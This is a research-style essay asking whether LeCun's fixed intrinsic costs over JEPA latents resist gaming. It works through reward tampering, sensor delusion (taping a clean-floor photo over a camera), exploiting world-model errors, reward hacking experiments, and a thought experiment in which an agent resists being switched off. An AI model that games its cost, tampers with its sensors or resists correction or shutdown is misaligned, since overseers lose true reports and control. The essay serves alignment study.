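# Whether fixed intrinsic costs over learned latent representations resist gaming

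## The claim and the planning architecture it concerns

Some proposed AI agents choose what to do by search. They predict the outcomes of possible courses of action, give each predicted outcome a numerical cost, and carry out the plan with the lowest total. In the design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun published in 2022, neural networks learn to make the predictions, but engineers write the most basic part of the cost by hand, and training never changes it. LeCun calls this part the intrinsic cost. He presents the design as a route to AI that is safe by construction, reasoning that an agent that can only lower a fixed cost should do what the people who wrote the cost intended.

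However, the fixed cost scores a latent representation, or latent, rather than the world itself. A latent is a vector of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute from camera images and other observations. An agent can therefore game the cost, reaching a low value without bringing about the state of the world that its designers meant to reward. The scope for gaming depends on how the cost, the latents and the search interact.

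### From a camera image to a plan

Suppose a robot arm bolted to a kitchen table has to put a cup from the table on a shelf, while a person sits at the far end and a camera watches from overhead. A neural network called the *encoder* turns the camera image into a latent. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small planner with such an encoder, which reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to a latent of 192 numbers.

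A second network, the *predictor*, takes the current latent and an action, such as a short move to the left, and estimates the latent that the next camera image would yield. The encoder and predictor together form the *world model*. A world model that learns to predict latents rather than pixels is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that no system can predict every pixel of a future video, so the encoder should drop unpredictable details. The encoder therefore keeps details based on whether they help prediction, regardless of whether a cost function will later need them.

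The *cost module* takes a latent and returns a single number, high for bad states. The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and searches for the cheapest one. In symbols, with o₀ for the first image, f for the encoder, g for the predictor, C for the cost and n for the number of steps the robot looks ahead:

z₀ = f(o₀)

zₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ, aₜ)

choose a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ to minimise C(z₁) + C(z₂) + … + C(zₙ)

Suppose the actor compares two three-step plans, with invented numbers for the costs. The straight path to the shelf brings the arm close to the person's face at the second step, and its three predicted latents cost 1, 8 and 0, for a total of 9. A path around the person uses more energy, but its latents cost 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 5, so the actor picks it. Only the starting latent came from a camera. The model predicted the rest, so 9 and 5 are *predicted costs*. The *true cost* is what the same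 function would return for the states that actually follow.

The robot then carries out the first action or first few actions, takes a new image, and plans again. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control.

The actor can search in more than one way. Every module in LeCun's design is differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change to each action would change the total and adjust the actions step by step. Maes and colleagues use a simpler procedure that needs no derivatives, the cross-entropy method (CEM):

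1. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the predictor and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest sequences, the "elites".
4. Move the distribution to the mean and variance of the elites, and return to the first step.

After the last round, the mean of the distribution serves as the plan. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round and keep 30, with up to 30 rounds on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, and 10 rounds on their other tasks. A single planning step on Push-T can therefore rank 9,000 imagined futures before the agent acts. CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets harder to use as the number of possible actions grows.

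### An immutable cost and a trainable critic

In the planning problem above, C could be any function. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives it a definite structure. It is the sum of an intrinsic cost (IC), which nothing may train, and a trainable cost (TC), which he also calls the critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

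TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

Here s, written z above, is the state of the world as the encoder or the predictor represents it. Each intrinsic term stands for a drive. For a robot, LeCun mentions equivalents of pain, such as excessive external force or dangerous heat, and of hunger, such as a low battery. He also allows for a drive to stand up and walk, and for social drives, including one that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, an account of the design from Meta AI, his employer at the time, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

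A force gauge can measure some of these quantities in the present without a neural network, but it cannot measure a force that has not yet occurred. To guide planning, the intrinsic cost therefore has to score predicted latents. An engineer must write a function that returns a high number whenever the latent represents "arm close to a face", but training determines which of the latent's 192 numbers carry that information and how. One remedy is to fit a *readout*, a function that recovers a named quantity, such as the distance between arm and face, from the latent. The readout adds another learned component between the world and the fixed cost.

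LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Such a drift could occur if training could adjust the intrinsic cost, because the system could then lower the cost by learning to score every state as comfortable instead of improving the state.

The critic lacks this protection because it is trainable. As the agent runs, the intrinsic cost module stores triplets of time, state and intrinsic cost in a memory. The critic later retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time after it, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error of its prediction of that cost. A good critic lets the agent estimate a state's distant consequences without running the predictor that far ahead. But the actor minimises the sum of the intrinsic cost and the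 critic's prediction, so a wrong prediction can lead the agent to a bad plan even though the intrinsic cost is unchanged. Some of the stored states may also be imagined, in which case the predictor's errors enter the critic's training data.

Only part of the intrinsic cost is immutable. Its terms (IC₁, IC₂ and so on) are fixed, but a separate module, the configurator, sets their weights to suit the task, and a term with a weight of zero has no effect on the plan. LeCun suggests limiting the configurator to this simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost, because anything more complex could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". A guardrail in this sense is a cost term or constraint that should exclude unsafe plans whatever the task. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn its job, and he calls the configurator the most mysterious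 module of the proposal.

Gradients of the cost can flow back through the predictor, the actor and the perception system, and LeCun lists both learning and planning among their uses. If the cost helps train the encoder, training can lower the cost by changing how the encoder represents a state, without any change to the cost function or the state itself.

Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun adds a second mode that acts without planning. In this mode, a policy network maps the current latent straight to an action, without using the predictor or the cost. The policy learns by imitating plans found by the slower planning mode, so its actions have low cost only to the extent that it imitates those plans well.

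### Controllable by design

LeCun has described the safety of such systems in similar words for years. His slides for a talk at Harvard called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" (LeCun, 2024). He repeated the phrase in Paris in February 2025, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and contrasted such systems with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which he said get their safety from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the behaviour a model's makers want. The phrase also appears in the title of a chapter on safety "by construction" in a December 2025 podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025).

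LeCun gave a longer version in August 2025, in reply to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, to give machines something like maternal instincts. LeCun said he had long wanted to build limits into the architecture, so that machines can act only to pursue the "objectives we give them" and only within guardrails, as quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He calls this objective-driven AI. His examples of guardrails, listed in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, range from subservience and empathy to specific rules such as not running people over, or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. These guardrails would serve the same role as instincts in animals.

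Some of the examples are much harder to write down than others. A rule about knives needs latents that represent the knife, the arm and the people, while a rule about empathy needs all of that and a definition of empathy.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). AMI Labs says on its website that it builds systems that "are controllable and safe" and plan "subject to safety guardrails".

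The most exact statement comes from the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026. There LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, draws the planning problem with a task cost on the final predicted state and guardrail costs on the predicted states along the way:

total cost = task cost of zₙ + guardrail costs of z₁, …, zₙ

He extends the scheme to planning at several levels of detail. In his example, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The upper level minimises the distance to Paris and chooses a taxi to the airport, and the lower level plans how to get down to the street. Each level has its own guardrails.

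The slides describe the guardrails both as costs and as a way to implement constraints, which are not quite the same. When costs are summed, other costs can outweigh a guardrail. In the kitchen example, the penalty of 8 for passing close to the face would not have stopped the robot if the detour had a cost of 10. A hard constraint would rule out the straight path whatever the cost of the detour. Read literally, the diagram shows guardrails as summed costs, although the word "guardrail" suggests hard constraints.

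Much of the case for this design rests on the ability to predict. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said at the same lecture that agents that act without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". He expects careful engineering and regulation to make systems with built-in guardrails safe, as they did with aircraft, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

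LeCun had not grown more worried by October 2026, despite a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He may well be right about the sandboxes. But LeCun also proposes to build agents that do exactly what their objectives ask, so his diagnosis leaves much of the responsibility with whoever writes the objective.

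### What working planners minimise

The JEPA planners that researchers have built and tested minimise something plainer than a set of drives. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel all plan towards a goal image, and none of the three uses hard-wired drives. In the kitchen, somebody would supply a photograph of the cup on the shelf. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent, and the actor looks for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to it. In LeWorldModel the cost is the squared distance

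‖zₙ − f(goal image)‖²

The three models differ mostly in how they obtain their latents. Maes and colleagues train the encoder and predictor together on recorded images and actions, without rewards. They describe DINO-WM as freezing an encoder already trained on about 124 million images and training only the predictor. V-JEPA 2-AC builds on a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. According to the abstract of its paper, which Language Log reprints, it then needed less than 62 hours of robot video before it could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories.

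Experiments on these systems bear on LeCun's claim because a distance formula, like an intrinsic cost, is a fixed function that takes learned latents as input. If the distance cost goes wrong because the latents are poor or the predictions fail, an intrinsic cost on the same latents would face the same problem.

The evidence is less direct in other respects. A goal image changes with every task, whereas a drive should stay the same across tasks. LeWorldModel's planning cost also has no critic or guardrail, and it scores only the last predicted state. A plan that knocks over a glass on the way to the shelf therefore incurs no penalty unless the spill still shows in the final latent. A guardrail cost on each predicted state is meant to penalize such events along the way. Tests of these planners can show whether learned latents can support a fixed cost, but they provide little evidence about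 whether a well-chosen set of drives would keep a robot safe.

The DINO-WM diagram in LeCun's Brown slides also contains a distance to a target state and no guardrail. In the same slides, LeCun presents the complete architecture as a "long-term vision", citing the 2022 paper.

### The argument in five premises

The slogan "safe by design" relies on the argument that an agent cannot game a fixed intrinsic cost. That argument needs five premises, and one can accept some of them while rejecting others.

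1. **Neither learning nor the agent changes the cost function.** LeCun's rule of immutability secures this for the terms of the intrinsic cost. It does not cover the critic or the weights that the configurator sets.

2. **The agent acts only to lower that cost on predicted states.** This describes the planning mode. A policy network that imitates earlier plans satisfies it approximately.

3. **The latents separate the states that matter and keep their meaning.** The encoder must not give the same latent to a safe state and a dangerous one, a fault that belongs to what researchers call collapse and that developers try to prevent with extra terms in the training objective. Nor may further training change what a given latent stands for after somebody has written a cost for it.

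4. **The predictions for the chosen plan come true.** Accuracy on average is not enough, since the search picks one plan out of thousands precisely because its prediction looks good.

5. **Low cost on the real state is what the designers want.** A drive to see joy in nearby faces, for instance, has to be a good stand-in for human welfare, and critics of hand-written drives doubt that any short list of them could be.

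If all five hold, the agent cannot achieve a low cost without the intended outcome. The agent picks a plan whose imagined outcome has a low cost. The real outcome matches the imagined one, so it produces the same latent, and only states that should have a low cost produce that latent. The cost function is still the one the designers wrote, and it assigns low costs only to outcomes they intended.

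## What gaming a cost means, and which forms a fixed cost prevents

An agent has gamed a cost when the cost falls but the state the designers intended does not come about. Suppose a household robot has to keep a room clean. Its intrinsic cost is high when the latent represents a dirty floor and near zero when it represents a clean one. If the cost drops to near zero while the floor stays dirty, the robot has gamed the cost.

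Incompetence alone does not meet the first part of the definition. A robot that pushes dust around all evening and still has a high cost has not gamed its cost function. The function still assigns a lower cost to a clean floor than to a dirty one, so better predictions or a longer search should help. The same improvements can make gaming worse, because a stronger search finds more ways to reach a low cost.

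Anyone who applies the test needs a way to check the floor that does not go through the cost, such as a person who walks in and looks. In simulation, experimenters can read the true state directly. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do so, and they define reward hacking as a change of policy from π to π′ for which

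J_R(π′) > J_R(π) but J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π)

Here R is the reward the agent observes, R* is the reward its designers intended, and J is the expected total of each. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. This definition is slightly narrower than the two-part test, which also counts an idle robot that starts covering its camera as gaming its cost, even though the floor is no dirtier than before and the robot's true performance has not fallen.

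For a planner, the test applies to the predicted cost, because that determines which plan the robot carries out. The plan's true cost may turn out to be high. This is gaming if the search selected the plan because of an error in the model's prediction, but not if the cost was high only because, for example, a wheel happened to skid on a wet tile.

### Five routes to a low cost

The robot could rewrite the cost function. If its software can write to the file that holds the function, it can replace it with one that returns zero for every latent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this with experiments in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains and forgot to eat. It also mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences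 of moves. A capable agent might therefore be able to change its own score even without obvious access to it.

If the cost is trainable, the robot could change it through the data or feedback that trains it. Suppose the owner rates the robot's work every night and software adjusts the cost to fit the ratings. If the robot polishes only the hallway, where the owner comes in, it gets high ratings, and the adjusted cost is soon low whenever the hallway is shiny, even if the rest of the home is dirty.

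A third way to game a cost is to change what the sensors show, for instance by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the camera lens. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving.

The robot could also exploit errors in its world model, in either the encoder or the predictor, by choosing a movement after which the model wrongly predicts a clean floor. Or it could satisfy a badly chosen cost exactly as written. For example, if the cost counts visible dirt, the robot can satisfy it by sweeping the dirt under the rug.

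| Route | What goes wrong | Cost after the robot has acted | Does immutability close the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the cost function | A different function does the scoring | Low | Yes for the intrinsic terms, if the robot really cannot write to them; no for the weights on those terms |
| Shifting a trainable cost | Training teaches the cost to accept a dirty floor | Low according to the trained cost | Yes for the intrinsic cost; no for the critic |
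| Changing what the sensors show | The camera image no longer shows the floor | Low | No |
| Exploiting model errors | The predicted floor differs from the real one | Usually high | No |
| Satisfying a badly chosen cost | The function rewards the wrong thing | Low | No, and immutability preserves the mistake |

The third column matters for anyone who monitors such a robot. Comparing predicted and true cost after the robot acts can expose model errors, but not a taped-over lens or a dirty rug, because in those cases the prediction and the outcome agree.

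Not all researchers classify these routes the same way. Everitt and colleagues group the first two as tampering with the reward function and treat sensor changes as tampering with its input. They do not analyze the badly chosen cost.

### The case for a fixed cost

A fixed cost prevents two important forms of gaming out of the five. Suppose the cost is w × d, where d is the amount of dirt that the latent represents and w is a positive parameter. If training could adjust w to lower the cost, the gradient with respect to w would be d, which is positive whenever the floor is dirty. Each training step would then shrink w, until dirt no longer added to the cost. With w fixed, gradient descent can lower the cost only through d, and a planner lowers d by choosing actions predicted to clean the floor. But if the cost gradient also trains the encoder, d can fall without any cleaning.

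A fixed cost also prevents an agent from raising its score by influencing human raters. Many systems learn their rewards from human judgements because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. An agent in such a system can earn reward by impressing people instead of doing the task, whenever impressing them is easier. Engineers might still use human ratings to build an intrinsic cost before deployment, but new ratings cannot change it once it is frozen.

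The remaining argument is that planning with the current cost function can make overwriting it a worse option than doing the task. Suppose a dirty floor costs a robot 10 per step, and cleaning takes three steps with predicted costs of 10, 5 and 0, or 15 in total. The robot could instead overwrite its cost file at once and leave the floor dirty. A planner that predicted the future readings of its own cost module would predict 0, 0 and 0, and would overwrite the file. LeCun's planner applies its current cost function to the predicted latents, which gives 10, 10 and 10. Overwriting therefore has a total cost of 30, so the planner chooses to clean.

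This argument does not depend on blocking the agent's access to its cost. "Immutable" means that training may not change the cost, but a robot with access to its own computer might still be able to edit the file. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely against increasingly capable agents. They think it is safer to build an agent that has nothing to gain from tampering.

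*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a related result for agents that can choose their own future decision rule. Such an agent never replaces its utility function, which scores outcomes, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict gain, and runs a program that the environment can neither read nor write. A household robot may well violate the last condition, because its computer is part of the physical environment in which its arm acts.

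### What the theory of reward tampering adds

Everitt and colleagues make the planning argument precise. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. To find such goals, they draw causal diagrams with arrows from actions to states and from states to rewards. Tampering with the reward function can be an instrumental goal only if a path leads from an action, through the function, to a reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out a goal but can't prove that an agent has it.

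A standard agent at time k maximises the rewards that its future functions will return:

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + … + R(sₘ; θₘ)

Here s is a state, m is the last time step, and θ stands for the parameters of the reward function in force at each moment. The alternative is current-reward-function optimisation, which scores every future state with the present parameters:

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + … + R(sₘ; θₖ)

The agent's actions cannot change θₖ, because θₖ is already set when the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own code.

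Future functions can still matter in one way, because they determine how the agent will act later. A small grid world shows the difference. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want diamonds there. Its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip the parameters itself by stepping on certain tiles. Everitt and colleagues work out what three optimal agents would do:

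- A standard agent changes the parameters so that both rocks and diamonds earn a reward, and collects both.
- A current-reward-function agent that takes its own future changes of mind into account avoids the user as well as the tiles, and goes on collecting rocks.
- A current-reward-function agent that plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions does not avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds as intended.

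So an agent that doesn't want to tamper can still resist correction. This is a worry for a fixed intrinsic cost, because somebody will eventually find a mistake in it and want to replace it.

LeCun's planning loop looks more like the third agent, because the actor plans as if it will carry out the whole sequence under the present cost. That favors correction, as long as nobody adds a model of how the robot's own cost will change.

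The critic might add such a model by accident. If the memory that trains it stores the weighted total of the intrinsic terms, the critic learns which states lead to low totals, whatever the reason. Suppose the configurator gives the dirt term a weight of zero whenever the robot is in "party mode". The critic could then learn to favour states where the owner switches party mode on. This would restore the standard agent's incentive through the trainable half of the cost. Storing each intrinsic term separately, without its weight, would avoid the problem.

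The guarantees also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that its contents affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the function's own parameters. For the agent that foresees its changes of mind, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully meet these conditions.

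Designers can also stop an agent from shifting its cost through feedback without making the cost immutable. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward as an unknown quantity that it cannot influence, and human feedback as evidence about it. Such an agent gains nothing by biasing the feedback, at least when similar assumptions hold. It may still seek more feedback, and could even interrogate the user by force. The designers must also supply a correct account of how feedback relates to what people want. A fixed cost doesn't need this account, but the designers have to get the cost right from the start.

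### Experiments with a frozen evaluator

The theory concerns what an optimal agent would plan to do, but a learning agent can develop bad habits without planning to. Suppose a cloth falls over the robot's camera and the resulting latent happens to resemble that of a clean floor. The memory then stores a covered-camera state with a low intrinsic cost, and the critic learns to rate such states as good. When the critic's ratings begin to affect the robot's plans, the present cost already includes this error.

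Opryshko and colleagues designed Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) for this kind of problem. It works with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, and it treats each new piece of experience as a proposed change to the agent:

1. The agent acts and observes a reward. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicted, it stores the experience as usual.
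2. If the reward is surprising, MCVL trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It simulates both copies and scores their behaviour with the agent's present reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

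Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated bodies, with ten training runs on each task. Every task contained a reward that the designers did not intend. In one, a robot arm meant to reach for a target could earn a bonus of 50 by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames, as if it were holding down a button. In another, a four-legged robot got extra reward when hard impacts at high speed disrupted its motion sensors.

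Ordinary learners exploited these rewards. On all seven tasks, agents with MCVL performed close to an "oracle" agent trained on the true reward. They first needed some experience without hacking. In a grid world where the agent moves a box, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for all ten runs to avoid the hack, while agents without this training did no better than the ordinary learner. On the three simulated bodies, the extra checks made training between 1.8 and 4.2 times slower.

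MCVL's evaluator is frozen only during each comparison and keeps learning in between. Opryshko and colleagues also ran a control experiment that comes closer to LeCun's intrinsic cost. They froze the reward model permanently after the initial training, let the rest of the agent keep learning from it, and removed the check on new experience. The agent then matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that fixing the scoring function prevents some gaming, because the ordinary learners differed mainly in following the corrupted reward.

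One of the two failures occurred in a grid world where a shortcut crosses a cell that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, although the designers want the agent to avoid the cell at all times. The supervisor was always present during initial training but only half the time afterwards. With the frozen model, nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst oracle run. The model had not been trained on rooms without a supervisor, and freezing it preserved its errors. The other failure involved misleading sensor readings.

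One run with the four-legged robot failed because the agent exploited errors in the frozen model. The agent's predicted reward rose far above anything it could achieve, while its real performance collapsed.

The frozen function in these experiments was a learned model, so a carefully written cost might do better. But the agents received grid positions or joint angles as input, and a cost on latents learned from images can fail in more ways. In their main experiments, Opryshko and colleagues simulated the two copies with each environment's true dynamics. They tried a learned dynamics model only in the box-moving task, where it worked just as well.

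The mathematical guarantee for MCVL has a similar limit. If the evaluator's estimate of the true return is never off by more than ε, accepting a piece of experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. The guarantee covers only one decision at a time, and it is weak if ε is large. Opryshko and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model already assigns high reward to collecting boosts, the check does not prevent this behaviour.

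### When the camera shows a clean floor

Suppose the robot tapes a sharp photograph of a clean floor over its lens. The camera now delivers the same image it would above a clean floor, so an encoder that reads one image at a time must return the same latent, however good it is. If the predictor's forecast was correct, the true cost equals the predicted cost. The cost function is still the one the designers wrote. The third of the five premises has failed, because a dirty room and a clean room now share a latent.

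If the cost scores only what is in view, the robot can get the same effect without tape by turning the camera towards a clean corner.

A planner that works towards a goal image could game its cost by putting a print of the goal photograph in front of the lens, which would bring the cost close to zero. Today's small planners probably have neither the means nor the training data to find such a plan, but a household robot with hands, a nearby printer and a good world model would have both.

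Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the general problem using a device they call the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can replace any observation with another. The agent programs the box as part of each action. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

An agent that maximises observed rewards between 0 and 1 will use the box to show itself a constant reward of 1. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most

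p × r + (1 − p)

so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns 0.8 on average, it has to be about 83% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

Their goal-seeking agent more closely resembles a planner with a goal image, because its goal is a condition on observations. Each extra step halves the value of success. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and the box can display success in one, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/512. An agent that tries to predict its own observations also uses the box, since it can program a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone most of the time, because it learns little about the world from fake observations. These arguments concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring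 and Orseau present most of them informally, without proofs.

In a footnote, Ring and Orseau say that a Gödel machine would also use the delusion box, even though it evaluates the future with its current reward function. Protecting a cost function, however well, does not protect the sensors that supply its input.

A robot that fools itself may not be as harmless as one that has broken down. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can alter. Under certain conditions, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and the only remaining threat is a change to its code.

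Steven Byrnes (2023) applies the same reasoning to LeCun's design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He imagines that engineers train a network to recognise happy people in video, freeze it, and make it part of the intrinsic cost. The agent finds that films of happy people lower its cost, and starts making them. While adjusting the settings, it discovers strange textures that lower the cost even further. When people try to switch off the film, the agent has a reason to stop them. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes a cost that reads video frames, whereas LeCun's reads latents. That difference would not help much if the latents encode only the current frame.

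The robot plans with the same latents that its cost uses, so with a photograph over its lens it will have trouble finding its charger. Everitt and colleagues make this point about any agent that shares its observations with its reward function. A hunger drive would therefore give the robot a reason to keep its lens uncovered. This protection is only partial, because the robot can charge first and cover the lens afterwards.

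### Costs on a remembered state

Hibbard proposes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes its utility from the model's hidden state. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them, and his evaluation rests on a model of the world built from past observations. People can also watch a film without believing that they are in it.

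In symbols, with h for the history, q for the learned model and z for the hidden states that the model may have passed through:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose the cleaning robot's cost is 10 when the floor is dirty and 0 when it is clean. The robot has seen dirt and is 95% sure the floor is dirty, so its expected cost is 9.5. If it tapes over the lens and its model represents the tape correctly, the new image carries no information about the floor, so the probability stays at 95% and the expected cost at 9.5. Sweeping might lower the probability to 5% and the expected cost to 0.5. If the cost were computed from the current image alone, taping over the lens would have reduced it to 0.

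Hibbard proves in a small example that such an agent does not delude itself. The environment has three on/off variables, and the agent observes two of them. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, and it can replace its observations with values it chooses. The variables follow a regular pattern, except that one of them flips unexpectedly in 1% of steps. An agent that faked its observations would miss the flips and guess worse, so it does not fake them. In a second example, where the agent predicts a variable it can observe, its average utility per step is 0.875 with real observations and 0.5 with fake ones.

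The examples are narrow because in both, the agent's actions don't affect the environment and its only task is to guess correctly. The agents keep observing because they need the information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, this incentive would disappear once they had learned the pattern.

Hibbard's proposal also requires a cost that depends on more than the latest image. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), his later book, explains that because the agent infers its model from the entire history, a utility function based on that model must also be a function of the entire history. A small goal-image planner, by contrast, encodes a single photograph as its target. In LeCun's full design, according to Meta AI, the world model should estimate information about the world that perception does not provide, and a short-term memory should keep track of the current state.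 If the intrinsic cost uses the world model's estimate, the design comes close to Hibbard's proposal.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this kind of cost as a belief-based reward. A belief state is the agent's internal summary of its history, which may be the internal state of a neural network. They find that an agent with a fixed reward function on its belief state need not have an incentive to tamper with its predictive model. This requires that the model is private and that the agent plans as if it would keep its present model. An agent that foresees changes to its model may try to preserve the current one, since a new model could represent the same situation with different numbers.

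An agent with no incentive to tamper with its model may still benefit from the tape. The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. For a hand-written cost, someone must find out which part of the latent represents "dirt on the floor, currently out of sight". Hibbard faces the same difficulty, because the designers must describe what they care about before the agent learns its model, and the learned model may contain nothing that matches the description.

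The model must also be accurate. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. In the camera example, the robot needs a model in which tape changes the picture but not the floor.

The second failure in the experiments with the frozen reward model occurred in a grid world where the agent has to water tomatoes and a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented the hack only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes, which let the evaluator tell actual watering from the illusion. The agent with the permanently frozen reward model had no such simulator, and its observed reward rose while its true performance fell. The comparison is not quite fair, as Opryshko and colleagues point out,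 because the two agents differed in more than the check on new experience. The experiment also does not show that an agent could learn such a simulator for itself.

Whether a JEPA would learn to keep representing the dirt after tape covers the lens depends on its training. Everitt and colleagues observe that training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent something only if some possible future observation reveals it. If the tape sometimes comes off during training and the dirt is still there, remembering the dirt improves the predictions. If nothing ever covers the lens, or whatever covers it never comes off, the model can forget the dirt without predicting any worse.

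## When the encoder merges states the cost should separate

A world model that has forgotten the dirt gives a dirty floor and a clean floor the same latent. From then on, rewriting the cost does not help. Let o₁ show the dirty room and o₂ the clean one, and let f be the encoder and c any cost function at all:

if f(o₁) = f(o₂), then c(f(o₁)) = c(f(o₂))

If the encoder maps two states to the same latent, c assigns them the same cost, however elaborate c is and even if it contains a readout for dirt. The same limit applies to the critic and to a hard constraint, because both take the latent as input. It also applies if o stands for a history of images instead of a single image.

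The designers can then only choose which mistake to make. Suppose one latent covers 100 kitchen situations, and in 10 of them the robot's arm is dangerously close to a face. A guardrail must either allow all 100, including the 10 dangerous ones, or block all 100, including the 90 harmless ones. *AnySafe* (2025) describes guardrails that engineers specify by similarity in latent space, with a calibrated threshold that sets the size of the forbidden region. Changing the threshold can make one mistake rarer and the other more common, but it can't separate situations that share a latent.

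### Total and partial collapse

Training a JEPA can merge states without any help from a badly behaved agent. The training error for one step is

‖g(f(oₜ), aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

where g is the predictor. An encoder that returns the same vector for every image brings this error to zero, since the predictor only has to return that vector too. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, point out that such a model predicts perfectly and is useless for anything else.

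In the kitchen, every predicted latent would be the same vector v, so every three-step plan would cost 3 × C(v), and the straight path past the person's face would tie with the detour. CEM would still keep 30 elites, but they would be no better than the 270 sequences it discards. A guardrail would also give a constant reading. A high reading would keep the robot from moving, which somebody would notice, but a low reading would satisfy the guardrail even while the arm swings at the person's face.

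Partial collapse is harder to spot because the latents still vary from image to image, even though they omit something that matters. JEPAs are prone to this because the training target is itself a latent. A model that predicts pixels has a higher error for every visible detail it gets wrong. In a JEPA, a detail that the encoder drops disappears from both the target and the prediction, so the error does not rise. It may even fall if the detail was hard to predict, as a person's head movements may well be.

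*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Keon Woo Kim, 2026) states the more general proposition that a latent can keep everything needed to predict future observations and still discard distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a latent keeps the information a cost depends on.

### Methods that prevent collapse

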